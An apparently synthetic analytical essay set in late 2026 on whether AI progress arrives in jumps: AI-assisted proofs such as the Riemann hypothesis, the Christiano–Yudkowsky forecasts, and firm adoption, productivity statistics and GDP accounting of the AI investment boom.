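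Few people expected the last step. Expert forecasters had put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that people and AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published in August, reported that Claude had tried the problem that summer and failed, although it had improved a long-standing result about how many of the relevant points obey the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof. The hypothesis was proved three months later, so AI's ability in this one field did rise abruptly, at least as outsiders experienced it.

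It is harder to say whether people lacked the ability or only the time. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo appeared. Masullo had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI, and it aimed to prove a more general result by a different route. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, Masullo had planned another year of work, and a note on page 522 is a reminder to state and prove the main theorems. Readers using AI models reported problems within about eight hours. Masullo's former supervisor, Brian Conrad, called the draft credible and without major gaps. If the draft can be repaired, people were able to prove the hypothesis without AI, and AI did so somewhat earlier.

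Alpöge did a good deal of the work. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Claude didn't work autonomously, and that years of preparation allowed Alpöge to steer it. Alpöge hasn't published the prompts or the cost of the computing, so outsiders can't divide the credit exactly. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. This is high-level gap-filling that required a person with rare abilities.

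Other proofs from the same week needed less human help. On November 23, Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues posted a solution to a problem that had been open for decades. Their method finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, in time proportional to the network's size. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three checked the argument, then simplified it. On the same day, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about which calculations are unavoidably slow. Aaronson's first impression was that the two proofs used similar techniques. Their release within hours of each other suggests that the models' general level of ability mattered more than any technique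 specific to one company.

Checking limits much other AI work, but it hardly slowed these results. The Riemann proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every logical step. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files and ran two independent checkers, and every check had passed by the day after the announcement. People still had to confirm that the theorems in the code match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but for that they had to read only five statements out of 17 million lines. The human time spent on checking therefore barely grows as the proof gets longer. Doctors and builders have no comparable automatic check, so progress in mathematics is a poor guide to how soon AI will do their work unsupervised.

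People still lack a full understanding of the proof. Alpöge admits to not yet following all of the mathematics, and when asked to write the proof out in words, Claude produced 250,000 pages that Alpöge called unreadable. The second draft of Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of three AI systems, was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen assumptions that the guide left unproved but the Lean code covers. Mathematicians who want to use the method elsewhere have to wait for a better explanation or let AI apply it.

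None of this has had much time to affect output, and some of it never will. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true and had already worked out many of its consequences. The new network method would make little difference on any real network, because the running time of the method it replaces was already nearly proportional to the network's size. Two of OpenAI's results from November 24 look more useful. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes them as faster ways to multiply tables of numbers, which AI systems do constantly, and to compute the Fourier transform, which phones and medical scanners rely on. For a signal with a million points, the new Fourier method needs about 4.5 times fewer steps in theory (the number of steps grows with *n*√log *n* instead of *n* log *n*). Engineers will have to test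 it on real hardware, because the formula leaves out a constant factor, and the gain disappears if each new step takes five times as long as an old one.

### How the forecasts of 2021 did

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, but they disagreed about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which the world's best school students try to solve six problems. Christiano recorded their final odds in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025 at less than 8%, up from an earlier guess of 4%. Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%.

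Yudkowsky came out ahead. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver standard, but experts had to translate the problems for them, and the systems took two to three days. A year later, an advanced version of its Gemini model read the problems in ordinary language and solved five of the six within the contest's time limit. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that official graders gave it 35 points out of 42. OpenAI reached the same level without officially entering, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). A comment under Christiano's post says Christiano confirmed the result.

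Christiano had also given a less than 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which is normally the sixth. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, notes that both companies' systems solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on 6. Christiano's forecast held, though Yudkowsky had given no odds to compare it with.

An AI did win gold, which Yudkowsky had thought twice as likely as Christiano had. On this evidence alone, someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky's judgement by about two to one. By Christiano's own method, AI revenue passing $10 billion is equally strong evidence for the smooth view, so the two results roughly cancel. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved in Christiano's favour by only about a tenth.

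The bet may not have tested their views of the economy at all. Christiano said in advance that it would reveal little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated proof and there was little trend to extrapolate. Even so, he expected a gold medal to raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, which would more than double the odds. An AI can win a medal years before it makes anything that people will pay much for, and both men's accounts allow for that.

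Ngo guessed that AI would succeed at mathematics, as it had at Go, through "shallow" thinking, meaning very many quick, pattern-like steps without much insight. AI has certainly succeeded, but it is much less clear whether its thinking was shallow, because neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky said how to measure depth. Yudkowsky remarked that the tasks AI does surprisingly early turn out to need surprisingly little depth. Taken as a rule, that would make every such success shallow by definition. Tao had said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant fields. That doesn't sound shallow, but Alpöge may have supplied part of the link. Ngo and Yudkowsky, who had made a similar guess, both deserve credit for predicting the outcome, but Ngo should get little credit for his explanation.

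Yudkowsky's 2021 forecast about companion chatbots has a mixed record. He guessed that they would be earning $1 billion a year before driverless cars could go wherever people drive. The order looks right so far, since companion apps had paying customers early and driverless cars still can't go everywhere, but it is doubtful that companion chatbots earn $1 billion a year. Estimates of app-store sales put dedicated companion apps at a little over $100 million in 2025, though many people also use general chatbots for company, and nobody knows what share of those subscriptions to count. Waymo's rides were already bringing in more than the dedicated apps. Yudkowsky had allowed that driverless cars might find a restricted use worth billions, but he meant the forecast to illustrate that AI makes its money where there is little regulation, and a heavily regulated service earned more than a barely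 regulated one.

### If the systems of 2026 already count as AGI

These cases are evidence about the years before AGI only if AGI hasn't already arrived. Daniela Amodei's remark about commercial models suggests that it has, in some sense, but most of the people in this debate still put it in the future. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, calls it totally wrong to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because current models still lack basic abilities to learn. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance of an AI able to overthrow the government within a year. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while the economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil gives 2040 as the median date for full automation. Their dates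 differ by more than a decade, but none of them thinks AGI has already arrived, and they are right if AGI means, as it does here, an AI able to do essentially all cognitive work.

In that case, one of Yudkowsky's forecasts was wrong. Ngo argued that before AI became generally intelligent, it would do scientific research better than people of well below average ability. Yudkowsky suspected that AI without much general intelligence would do it worse than even those people. Today's models are better at mathematical research than almost everyone. They haven't shown the same skill in laboratory science, where no program can check the answer, but their skill in mathematics alone makes it look much easier than Yudkowsky thought for AI to reach a level between unskilled people and great scientists.

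If today's models count as generally intelligent, their research ability doesn't count against that forecast, because no AI short of general intelligence has done research well. But the break it predicts should then have happened already, and drug trials still take years and Waymo still needs its permits. Christiano's forecast would look doubtful too, since world output didn't double in four years before general AI arrived. Only the people who expected gradual change throughout would look right.

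Yudkowsky can reply that a break in output requires an AI that can operate without the human economy, and that current models plainly can't. He still treats the Riemann proof as a warning, comparing it to a company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Understanding AI suggests instead that the skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. Either view could be right. But if only an AI that bypasses the human economy counts as AGI, then a break in output follows from the definition, and no system that leaves growth unchanged could be evidence against the forecast.

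## How firms, workers and rules pass AI on to the economy

Until AI can bypass the human economy, it adds to output only when firms pay for it, employees use it and regulators permit it. Each firm has its own point at which AI becomes worth adopting. As with the thresholds for chains of steps, the effect on output is smoother when firms reach these points at different times, but it also depends on how much AI is already worth to firms when they reach them.

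### A hundred firms

Suppose AI could save each of 100 equal-sized firms $100,000 in the first year, $200,000 in the second, and $100,000 more each year after that as it improves. Using AI costs each firm a fixed sum every year, mostly for staff time spent adapting procedures and checking results. A firm adopts AI as soon as the saving covers this cost. In the "Most costs alike" column, 82 of the firms have costs between $500,000 and $600,000. In the other columns, costs are spread evenly from zero to $1 million.

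| Year | Costs differ widely | Most costs alike | Costs halve in year 4 | AI illegal until year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 firms | 2 firms | 10 firms | 0 firms |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 6 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 8 | 80 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | 92 | 100 | 60 |
| 7 | 70 | 94 | 100 | 70 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When most costs are alike, 82 firms adopt AI in the same year, but on average each saves only $50,000 more than it spends. The total saving after costs rises by $5.1 million that year, slightly less than the $5.5 million when costs differ widely. After that, the total grows much faster than before, by $9.3 million in year 7 compared with $0.9 million in year 5, because almost every firm now benefits each time AI improves.

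Lifting a ban, by contrast, raises the total saving from nothing to $18 million in one year, because most of the 60 firms that adopt AI would have gained from it years earlier. When costs halve, the total rises by $11.5 million that year instead of $3.5 million. The number of adopters is therefore a poor guide to jumps in output. Output jumps when firms gain access to AI that was already worth much more than it cost, or when costs fall for many firms at once.

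Legal changes are the clearest way for many firms to adopt AI at once. If one national authority lifts a ban, every firm can act on the same day. Where many authorities decide separately, as US states do with driverless taxis, the rules change on different dates. Employers also make their own rules, and they have loosened them quickly but one at a time. Many restricted ChatGPT when it first appeared. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots can help with and found that by late 2024, about 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use and only 6% prohibited it.

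A sharp fall in the price of chatbots would have a smaller effect, since they already cost little compared with the staff time needed to use them well. A price fall could matter more for agents that run for hours on expensive computers. The largest effect would come from agents that needed no reorganisation, like Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker. They would remove most of the fixed cost for every firm at about the same time, which goes further than halving it.

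A recession could also lead many firms to reorganise at the same time. By October 2026, US companies had attributed 208,000 layoffs since May 2023 to AI, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is roughly one job in 750. But Goldman Sachs also found that companies have historically held back automation layoffs until downturns, as reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If they do so again, output will be falling for other reasons when they reorganise, and the gain will appear in the recovery, when output will grow faster than employment.

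### When firms and workers wait for one another

A firm's threshold for buying AI can also depend on what other people do. Suppose an AI system costs $100,000 a year and raises what a firm's staff produce by 10%. With untrained staff, who produce $900,000 a year, the system would add only $90,000, so the firm wouldn't buy it. With trained staff, who produce $1.2 million, it would add $120,000, so the firm would. But workers will pay for training only if they expect firms to buy such systems, so the same economy could end up with both training and AI investment or with neither, depending on what people expect.

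*AI Investment and Economic Growth* (Suzusho, 2026) models a whole economy in which spending on AI improves technology only above a threshold. Firms put a share *α* of their output into AI, and all face the same threshold, *k*. When *α* exceeds *k*, technology improves by *η*(*α* − *k*), where *η* measures how efficiently firms turn spending into better technology. If *k* is 10% and *η* is 2, spending 9% of output has no effect, while spending 15% makes technology 10% better. The threshold represents everything a firm needs before AI is useful to it, including tidy data, computing infrastructure, legal compliance and new procedures.

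For intermediate values of *η* and of the return to education, Suzusho finds two possible paths. On one, technology and skills grow together at a constant rate, and on the other, firms spend less than *k* and growth is zero. A change in expectations could therefore matter as much as a change in AI, and an economy might cross the threshold even if the AI systems on sale had not changed.

But the model only weakly supports a jump. It assumes that all firms are identical, so they cross the threshold together or not at all. If their costs differed, a few would invest early and give workers a reason to train, and other firms would follow. The model also has no mechanism for moving an economy from one path to the other, and each of its two periods is half a lifetime. Suzusho's examples fit almost any outcome, since the United States and China count as growing despite a high threshold, and Japan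 as stuck despite a low one. Suzusho concedes that *k* is very hard to measure.

### Why measured productivity can fall first

Reorganisation also affects productivity statistics. In 2021 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a "productivity J-curve", in which a major new technology first lowers measured productivity and later raises it.

Suppose a firm with 100 employees sells $10 million of services a year. To prepare for AI, five of them spend a year designing new procedures, cleaning up records and training their colleagues. Sales fall to $9.5 million, and measured productivity falls by 5%. The firm has also produced a better way of working, but statisticians mostly don't count it because the firm hasn't sold it to anyone. They do count computers and software that a firm buys. The next year the five return to their usual work and sales reach $10.8 million.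 Measured productivity rises by almost 14%, although the firm is only 8% more productive than before the preparations.

The size of the dip across the economy depends on how many firms reorganise at the same time. If a tenth of them start each year, measured output falls by 0.5% in the first year and then rises by about 0.8% a year for most of the next decade. If they all start in the same year, it falls by 5% and then jumps by 14%. The J-curve therefore makes the change look more abrupt than it is when firms reorganise together, but has almost no effect when they start in different years.

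Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting this kind of hidden investment for computer hardware and software would have put US total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. Firms seem to be making similar investments in AI. In the Danish survey, about 26% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described involved fitting chatbots into the workplace, and another 35% involved checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance.

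The J-curve is hard to confirm as an explanation because a disappointing technology would also produce several years without measurable gains. We can tell the two apart only when the hidden investment pays off, or if somebody measures how much firms are spending on it. Some of the work that AI creates for Danish firms also looks permanent. They may have to check AI's answers for as long as it makes mistakes, whereas they need to write an AI policy only once.

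### Steam, electricity and computers

Earlier technologies that spread through the whole economy took decades to have their largest effect on productivity.

| Technology | Early milestone | Largest measured effect | Approximate addition to yearly productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | James Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850–70 | 0.4 percentage points |
| Electric motors in US factories | New York's first central power station, 1882 | 1919–29 | 2.5 points, in manufacturing only |
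| Computers in the United States | First commercial computers, 1951 | 1995–2000 | 0.7 points |

The figures for steam come from the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who in 2004 estimated how much it added to the growth of British labour productivity. Until 1830 steam added about 0.02 percentage points a year or less, too little for anyone at the time to notice. It added 0.2 points a year between 1830 and 1850, and 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870. Early engines burned so much coal that they were profitable only in a few places, such as mines, and the large gains came only with more efficient engines and railways.

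Electricity is the best-known case of slow reorganisation, thanks to a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. At first, factory owners often replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor and could stand wherever the work required. That usually required a new, single-storey building, and few owners would tear down a sound factory to build one.

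US manufacturing productivity hardly grew between 1909 and 1919, but grew by more than 5% a year in the following decade. David attributed about half of the acceleration to electric motors. Since manufacturing was roughly a quarter of the economy, his estimate implies that motors added about 0.6 percentage points to annual economic growth.

The gains from computers also came late. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US labour productivity growth rose by about one percentage point in the second half of the 1990s. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, attributed about two thirds of that rise to computers and related technology. The faster growth had faded by the mid-2000s.

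None of the three made total output jump. American factories came closest in the 1920s, when they achieved gains that had been possible for years. But that acceleration was spread over a decade and confined to manufacturing.

AI is cheaper and faster to adopt than these technologies were. A firm can subscribe to a chatbot without waiting for a building to wear out, and Humlum and Vestergaard cite research that found workers took up AI faster than any earlier technology. A quarter of US workplaces use AI four years after ChatGPT's release, while electricity supplied less than a twentieth of factory power seventeen years after New York's power station opened. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a workplace counts as using AI even if only one person drafts letters with a chatbot, whereas David's figure is a share of all factory power. AI can also already write some of the software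 that connects it to a firm's systems, whereas a motor couldn't help redesign the factory.

The historical cases are therefore good reason to think that reorganisation delays the gains from AI, but they are little guide to how long the delay will last, and three cases are too few to rule out a jump. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes about AI's future are largely disputes about how to read the history of technology. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, for example, accepts that every technology levels off, but thinks each one rises more steeply than the last, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Long trends have also misled people such as the historian Henry Adams, who in the 1900s used the growth of coal mining to predict that technological progress would become almost vertical by 2025.

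### What workers do with the time they save

In controlled experiments, AI often makes particular tasks much faster. In 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang had professionals do short writing tasks, and those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and produced better work. When a company gave more than 5,000 customer-support agents an AI assistant, they resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the newest agents improved most. But each of these gains applies to one kind of task. If writing takes up a tenth of someone's week, doing it in 40% less time frees only 4% of the week.

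Experienced people working on their own projects may gain less. Between February and June 2025, METR had skilled open-source programmers do a random selection of their tasks with AI and the rest without it. The programmers thought AI was speeding them up, but tasks took them 19% longer with it (the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 39%). A follow-up that began in August 2025 covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten people from the original study and 4% less for the 47 newcomers, but both estimates are consistent with no effect.

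METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI helped most were dropping out of the experiment. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so programmers gave up less money by refusing. One programmer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which could mean that AI saved effort as well as time.

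If AI mainly makes work easier, workers might keep most of the benefit themselves and output would barely change. An experiment by Eleanor Dillon and colleagues provides some evidence of this. They gave Microsoft's AI assistant to randomly chosen staff at 66 firms. Those who used it spent two hours less on email each week and worked less outside their normal hours, but the researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of work these staff did.

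The Danish evidence suggests that workers use most of the time they save to do more work. Humlum and Vestergaard combined their survey of 25,000 workers with official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. About 85% of chatbot users said they put saved time into other tasks, about 30% said they did more of the same task, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. People could give more than one answer. Yet the records show no effect on hours or earnings, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2%. This holds even for people who used chatbots every day.

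Records of pay and hours can miss a rise in output, however. They don't change if an accountant serves 5% more clients in the same hours for the same salary. Company accounts might show the difference, but those available to the researchers stopped in 2022. The saved time may also go into less valuable work. Someone who saves 4% of the week and spends it on tasks worth half as much per hour produces only 2% more. Some of the new tasks add nothing to output. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of AI, largely from monitoring and responding to their students' use of it.

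A minority of chatbot users moved to different jobs, mostly in IT support and clerical work, where newcomers need no formal qualification. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. AI seems to have supplied some of the expertise they lacked, which would make it easier for people to move to tasks that AI doesn't do. But too few people changed jobs to affect the average.

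American data are newer and point slightly the other way. An updated version of *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) compares the first half of 2026 with the same months of 2023. Greater exposure to AI was associated with about 12 more minutes of work a week and about 2% higher real hourly pay, though the pay figure is the least robust of the main results. Working hours should have fallen if people were taking the benefit of AI as free time. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that most frequent users in the United States notice no change in mental effort, although they spend less time searching and writing.

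Firms have also released few workers for other employers to hire. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports on an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. In the past year, 11% of the firms that use AI had cut staff, compared with 12% of those that don't. Call centres are an exception, with US employment 39% below its earlier trend. In most firms, then, workers use the time AI saves for other tasks in their existing jobs. This avoids the delay of retraining, but time saved in an office rarely provides a worker for a hospital or building site, where the shortage may be.

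### How far AI had spread by late 2026

The pollster Gallup regularly asks US employees how often they use AI at work. The figures below come from Kemp's reports *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, and from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*.

| Survey | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
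| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

Employees' use of AI has risen quickly but steadily. The share who use it daily grew by six percentage points in the last year, and at that rate would reach half by about 2032. Use is concentrated in technology, where 44% of employees use AI every day, compared with no more than 17% in most other industries. In a May 2026 survey, 65% of employees whose organisations had introduced AI thought it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how the organisation works.

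Figures for businesses vary much more, mainly because they measure different things. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of businesses using AI at 17–20% between December 2025 and May 2026, and the share had reached 25.0% in the data Lichtenberg reports. Most businesses are small, however, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), from the same bureau, finds that the 18% of firms using AI last winter employed 32% of workers.

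The consulting firm McKinsey gets much higher figures. Almost nine in ten of its respondents say their organisation regularly uses AI somewhere, but more than a third work for organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through the bank's training programme, in which 86% used AI but only 15% had made it a full part of their core operations.

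The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, which gives a rough test of whether adoption thresholds are clustered. If a common obstacle suddenly disappeared, far more firms would adopt AI than had planned to. At the start of 2025, about 9% expected to be using it by the middle of the year, and a Federal Reserve (2026) note finds that actual adoption matched that forecast. In late 2026, adoption was 2.3 percentage points above what firms had predicted six months earlier, and managers expect 28.2% of workplaces to be using AI within another six months. (The bureau broadened its question in November 2025, but each comparison of forecast and actual adoption uses only one version.) So AI is now spreading a little faster than managers expect, but adoption has not jumped by anything like 82 firms in a hundred at once.

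Firms' profits have changed less than their use of AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents say AI has made them more productive, but the share who see any effect on their organisation's operating profit is about the same as a year before. Output can grow without profits rising. If every firm in an industry saves the same amount, competition may force them all to cut prices, so customers get more for their money while profits stay the same. But firms that gained a lot from AI before their rivals did should earn more for a while, and few seem to be doing so.

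### Personal agents, and what a jump would take

Firms have adopted agents more slowly than chatbots. In McKinsey's survey of May and June 2026, only 12% of respondents said their organisation was using agents on a large scale in IT, the most common use, and 3% in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Personal agents, which act for an individual through that person's own accounts, spread much faster in the autumn. One person can set one up in an evening without persuading a committee or training colleagues. When setup takes so little effort, almost everyone finds an agent worth adopting at about the same point.

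Personal agents show that people can adopt AI suddenly, but they don't make a jump in output likely. Much of what they do, such as comparing prices or arranging a holiday, replaces unpaid time, which GDP doesn't count. An employee who uses one at work may finish paperwork sooner but still have to wait for a colleague's approval. People can start using AI quickly on their own, but regular use depends much more on their employer. In Danish workplaces that offered no encouragement, tools or training, about 41% of workers had tried chatbots but only 7% used them daily. Where employers provided all three, 28% used them daily.

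The size of a jump in growth depends on how many firms adopt AI at once and how much each one gains. Suppose that AI makes an adopting firm 4% more productive. If the share of the economy using it rises by about six percentage points a year, roughly the pace that US firms expect, AI adds about 0.25% a year to total output. If half of the economy instead adopted AI in a single year, because firms could use agents without reorganising, it would add 2% to output that year, enough to double ordinary growth. For a much larger jump, AI would have to raise each firm's productivity far more, and firms must have been unable to use it until then.

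Up to late 2026, differences between firms have done more to make AI's effect gradual than to build up a sudden one. Managers are adopting AI at different times and mostly starting with modest uses, so there is little sign that one shared obstacle is holding back large gains. Some adoption is also being delayed, and this would be more likely to cause a sudden jump if AI kept improving while laws or liability rules kept whole industries from using it. The savings available to hospitals, airlines and power companies could then grow every year, with none of them able to start collecting those savings until the date the rules changed.

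## What output statistics and forecasts show

If AI makes firms only a little more productive, and they adopt it at different times, it should have had little effect on national output so far. The official figures are consistent with this. US output grew by just under 3% in both 2023 and 2024. It grew by 2.1% in 2025, and in September 2026 the Federal Reserve forecast 2.3% for the year, according to MFD.RU's *ВВП США в III квартале вырос на 4.3%* (2026). *Economy Is Running Hot on Strong Consumer Spending Growth* (Richter, 2026) puts the average over the past twenty years at 2.2%. The International Monetary Fund estimates that world output grew a little over 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, slightly slower than in the two decades before the pandemic.

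Growth looks more dramatic in the latest quarter. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives an annualized rate of 4.3% for July to September, which means the economy grew by about 1.1% in those three months. One fast quarter is weak evidence, though, because these rates vary widely. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports 0.1% for the first quarter of 2025, 4% for the second and 0.2% for the fourth.

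### Output per hour

Labour productivity is a better place to look for AI, because output also grows when more people work.

| Period | Yearly growth in US output per hour |
|---|---|
| Average since 1947 | 2.1% |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2023 | about 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

The comparison of the periods before and after 2019 comes from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 2024 and 2025 figures are from Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, and the 2023 figure is an earlier estimate from CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*.

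U.S. productivity has grown 0.7 percentage points a year faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle. But that cycle was unusually slow, and the recent rate is about the average since 1947. Productivity grew nearly 3% a year from 1947 to 1973, and again around the turn of the century, without generative AI. The timing of the recent growth doesn't fit AI very well either. Growth was fastest in 2024 and then slowed, while the share of employees using AI every day doubled between spring 2025 and August 2026.

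AI could raise growth by too little to detect in the statistics. Suppose that productivity growth normally varies by about one percentage point from year to year, and that economists require a difference of two standard errors to accept that it has changed. They could detect a two-point increase with one year of data. A one-point increase would take four years to detect, and a quarter-point increase, about what the current pace of adoption might produce, would take 64. So the figures provide good evidence against a large effect, but almost none about whether there is a small one.

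Comparing industries removes some of the noise, since booms and recessions affect most of them together. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, sort US industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and information, than in the least exposed, which includes construction and hospitality. But these trends have been fairly consistent over time, so the gap in growth rates probably has causes older than generative AI. If that gap widened, it would be better evidence of an effect from AI, though something else the exposed industries share could also be the cause.

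### Building data centres is not the same as using AI

AI has affected GDP mainly through investment, which *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) distinguishes from AI's debated effects on productivity. Statisticians calculate GDP by adding consumer spending, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracting imports, because the other items already include them. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $75 million of that pays for chips and servers from abroad, investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $75 million and GDP rises by $25 million. The foreign equipment has no direct effect on GDP. The 3.32 points that Richter says the trade deficit took off third-quarter growth are therefore an accounting entry, not lost production.

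Soto and colleagues estimate the net effect by adding up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computing equipment, then adjusting for trade in computers and their parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their results for two quarters, in percentage points of annualised growth:

| Quarter | AI-related investment | Net imports of computers and parts | Net effect |
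|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | +0.75 | −0.61 | +0.14 |
| First quarter of 2026 | +1.18 | −0.45 | +0.73 |

In the third quarter of 2026, the effects of AI spending and imports on US GDP growth roughly cancelled out, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), although that calculation leaves out data centre construction. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* cites analysts who estimated that imports alone reduced growth by about 1.5 percentage points. They attributed some of that reduction to companies stocking up on solar components and similar goods before a tariff took effect in December. Fast growth that summer was therefore not the direct result of building data centres.

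A much larger figure had circulated a year earlier. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that the Harvard economist Jason Furman had found almost no growth in early 2025 after removing investment in data centres and information technology. His calculation didn't remove the imported equipment from the import figures, and it couldn't allow for what builders, lenders and power companies would have done without that investment. Many people still took it to mean that AI was keeping the economy growing.

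Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, simulated the effect of the AI buildout using a model of the US economy that the Federal Reserve uses. In the simulation, the whole buildout has raised GDP by about 0.3%. With the accompanying rise in share prices included, GDP is 0.6% higher and unemployment is about 0.3 percentage points lower. That is a small effect for one of the largest peacetime investment booms in American history. One reason is that the economy was already near full employment, so extra spending on AI pushes up interest rates and leaves less for housing and other investment.

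Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, describes the same competition for resources. Investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, and firms in parts of the country can't find construction workers. AI can't yet do construction work, so labour is still a bottleneck, and building a data centre takes workers away from other projects.

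Share prices have probably mattered more than construction. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate that Americans spend about 2.7 cents more for each extra dollar of share wealth, which would explain about half of the 2% growth in consumer spending in 2025. Consumer spending is 69% of the economy, so this is about 0.7 percentage points of growth in demand, some of which went to imports. The figure is larger than Furman's partly because it covers gains in all shares, not just those connected with AI.

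If AI shares crashed and companies stopped building, Furman's model implies that these effects would roughly reverse, and faster than they built up. The fall in output would be a sudden effect of AI, but it would reflect a change in investors' expectations rather than in what AI systems can do. It would therefore be very weak evidence about which of the four positions is right.

### What AI companies earn and spend

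Christiano's 2023 guess that AI revenue would reach $10 billion by 2025 or 2026 turned out to be too low. Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* reports that OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025 and Anthropic about $4.7 billion, for a total of nearly $18 billion from those two companies alone. OpenAI was aiming for $30 billion in 2026.

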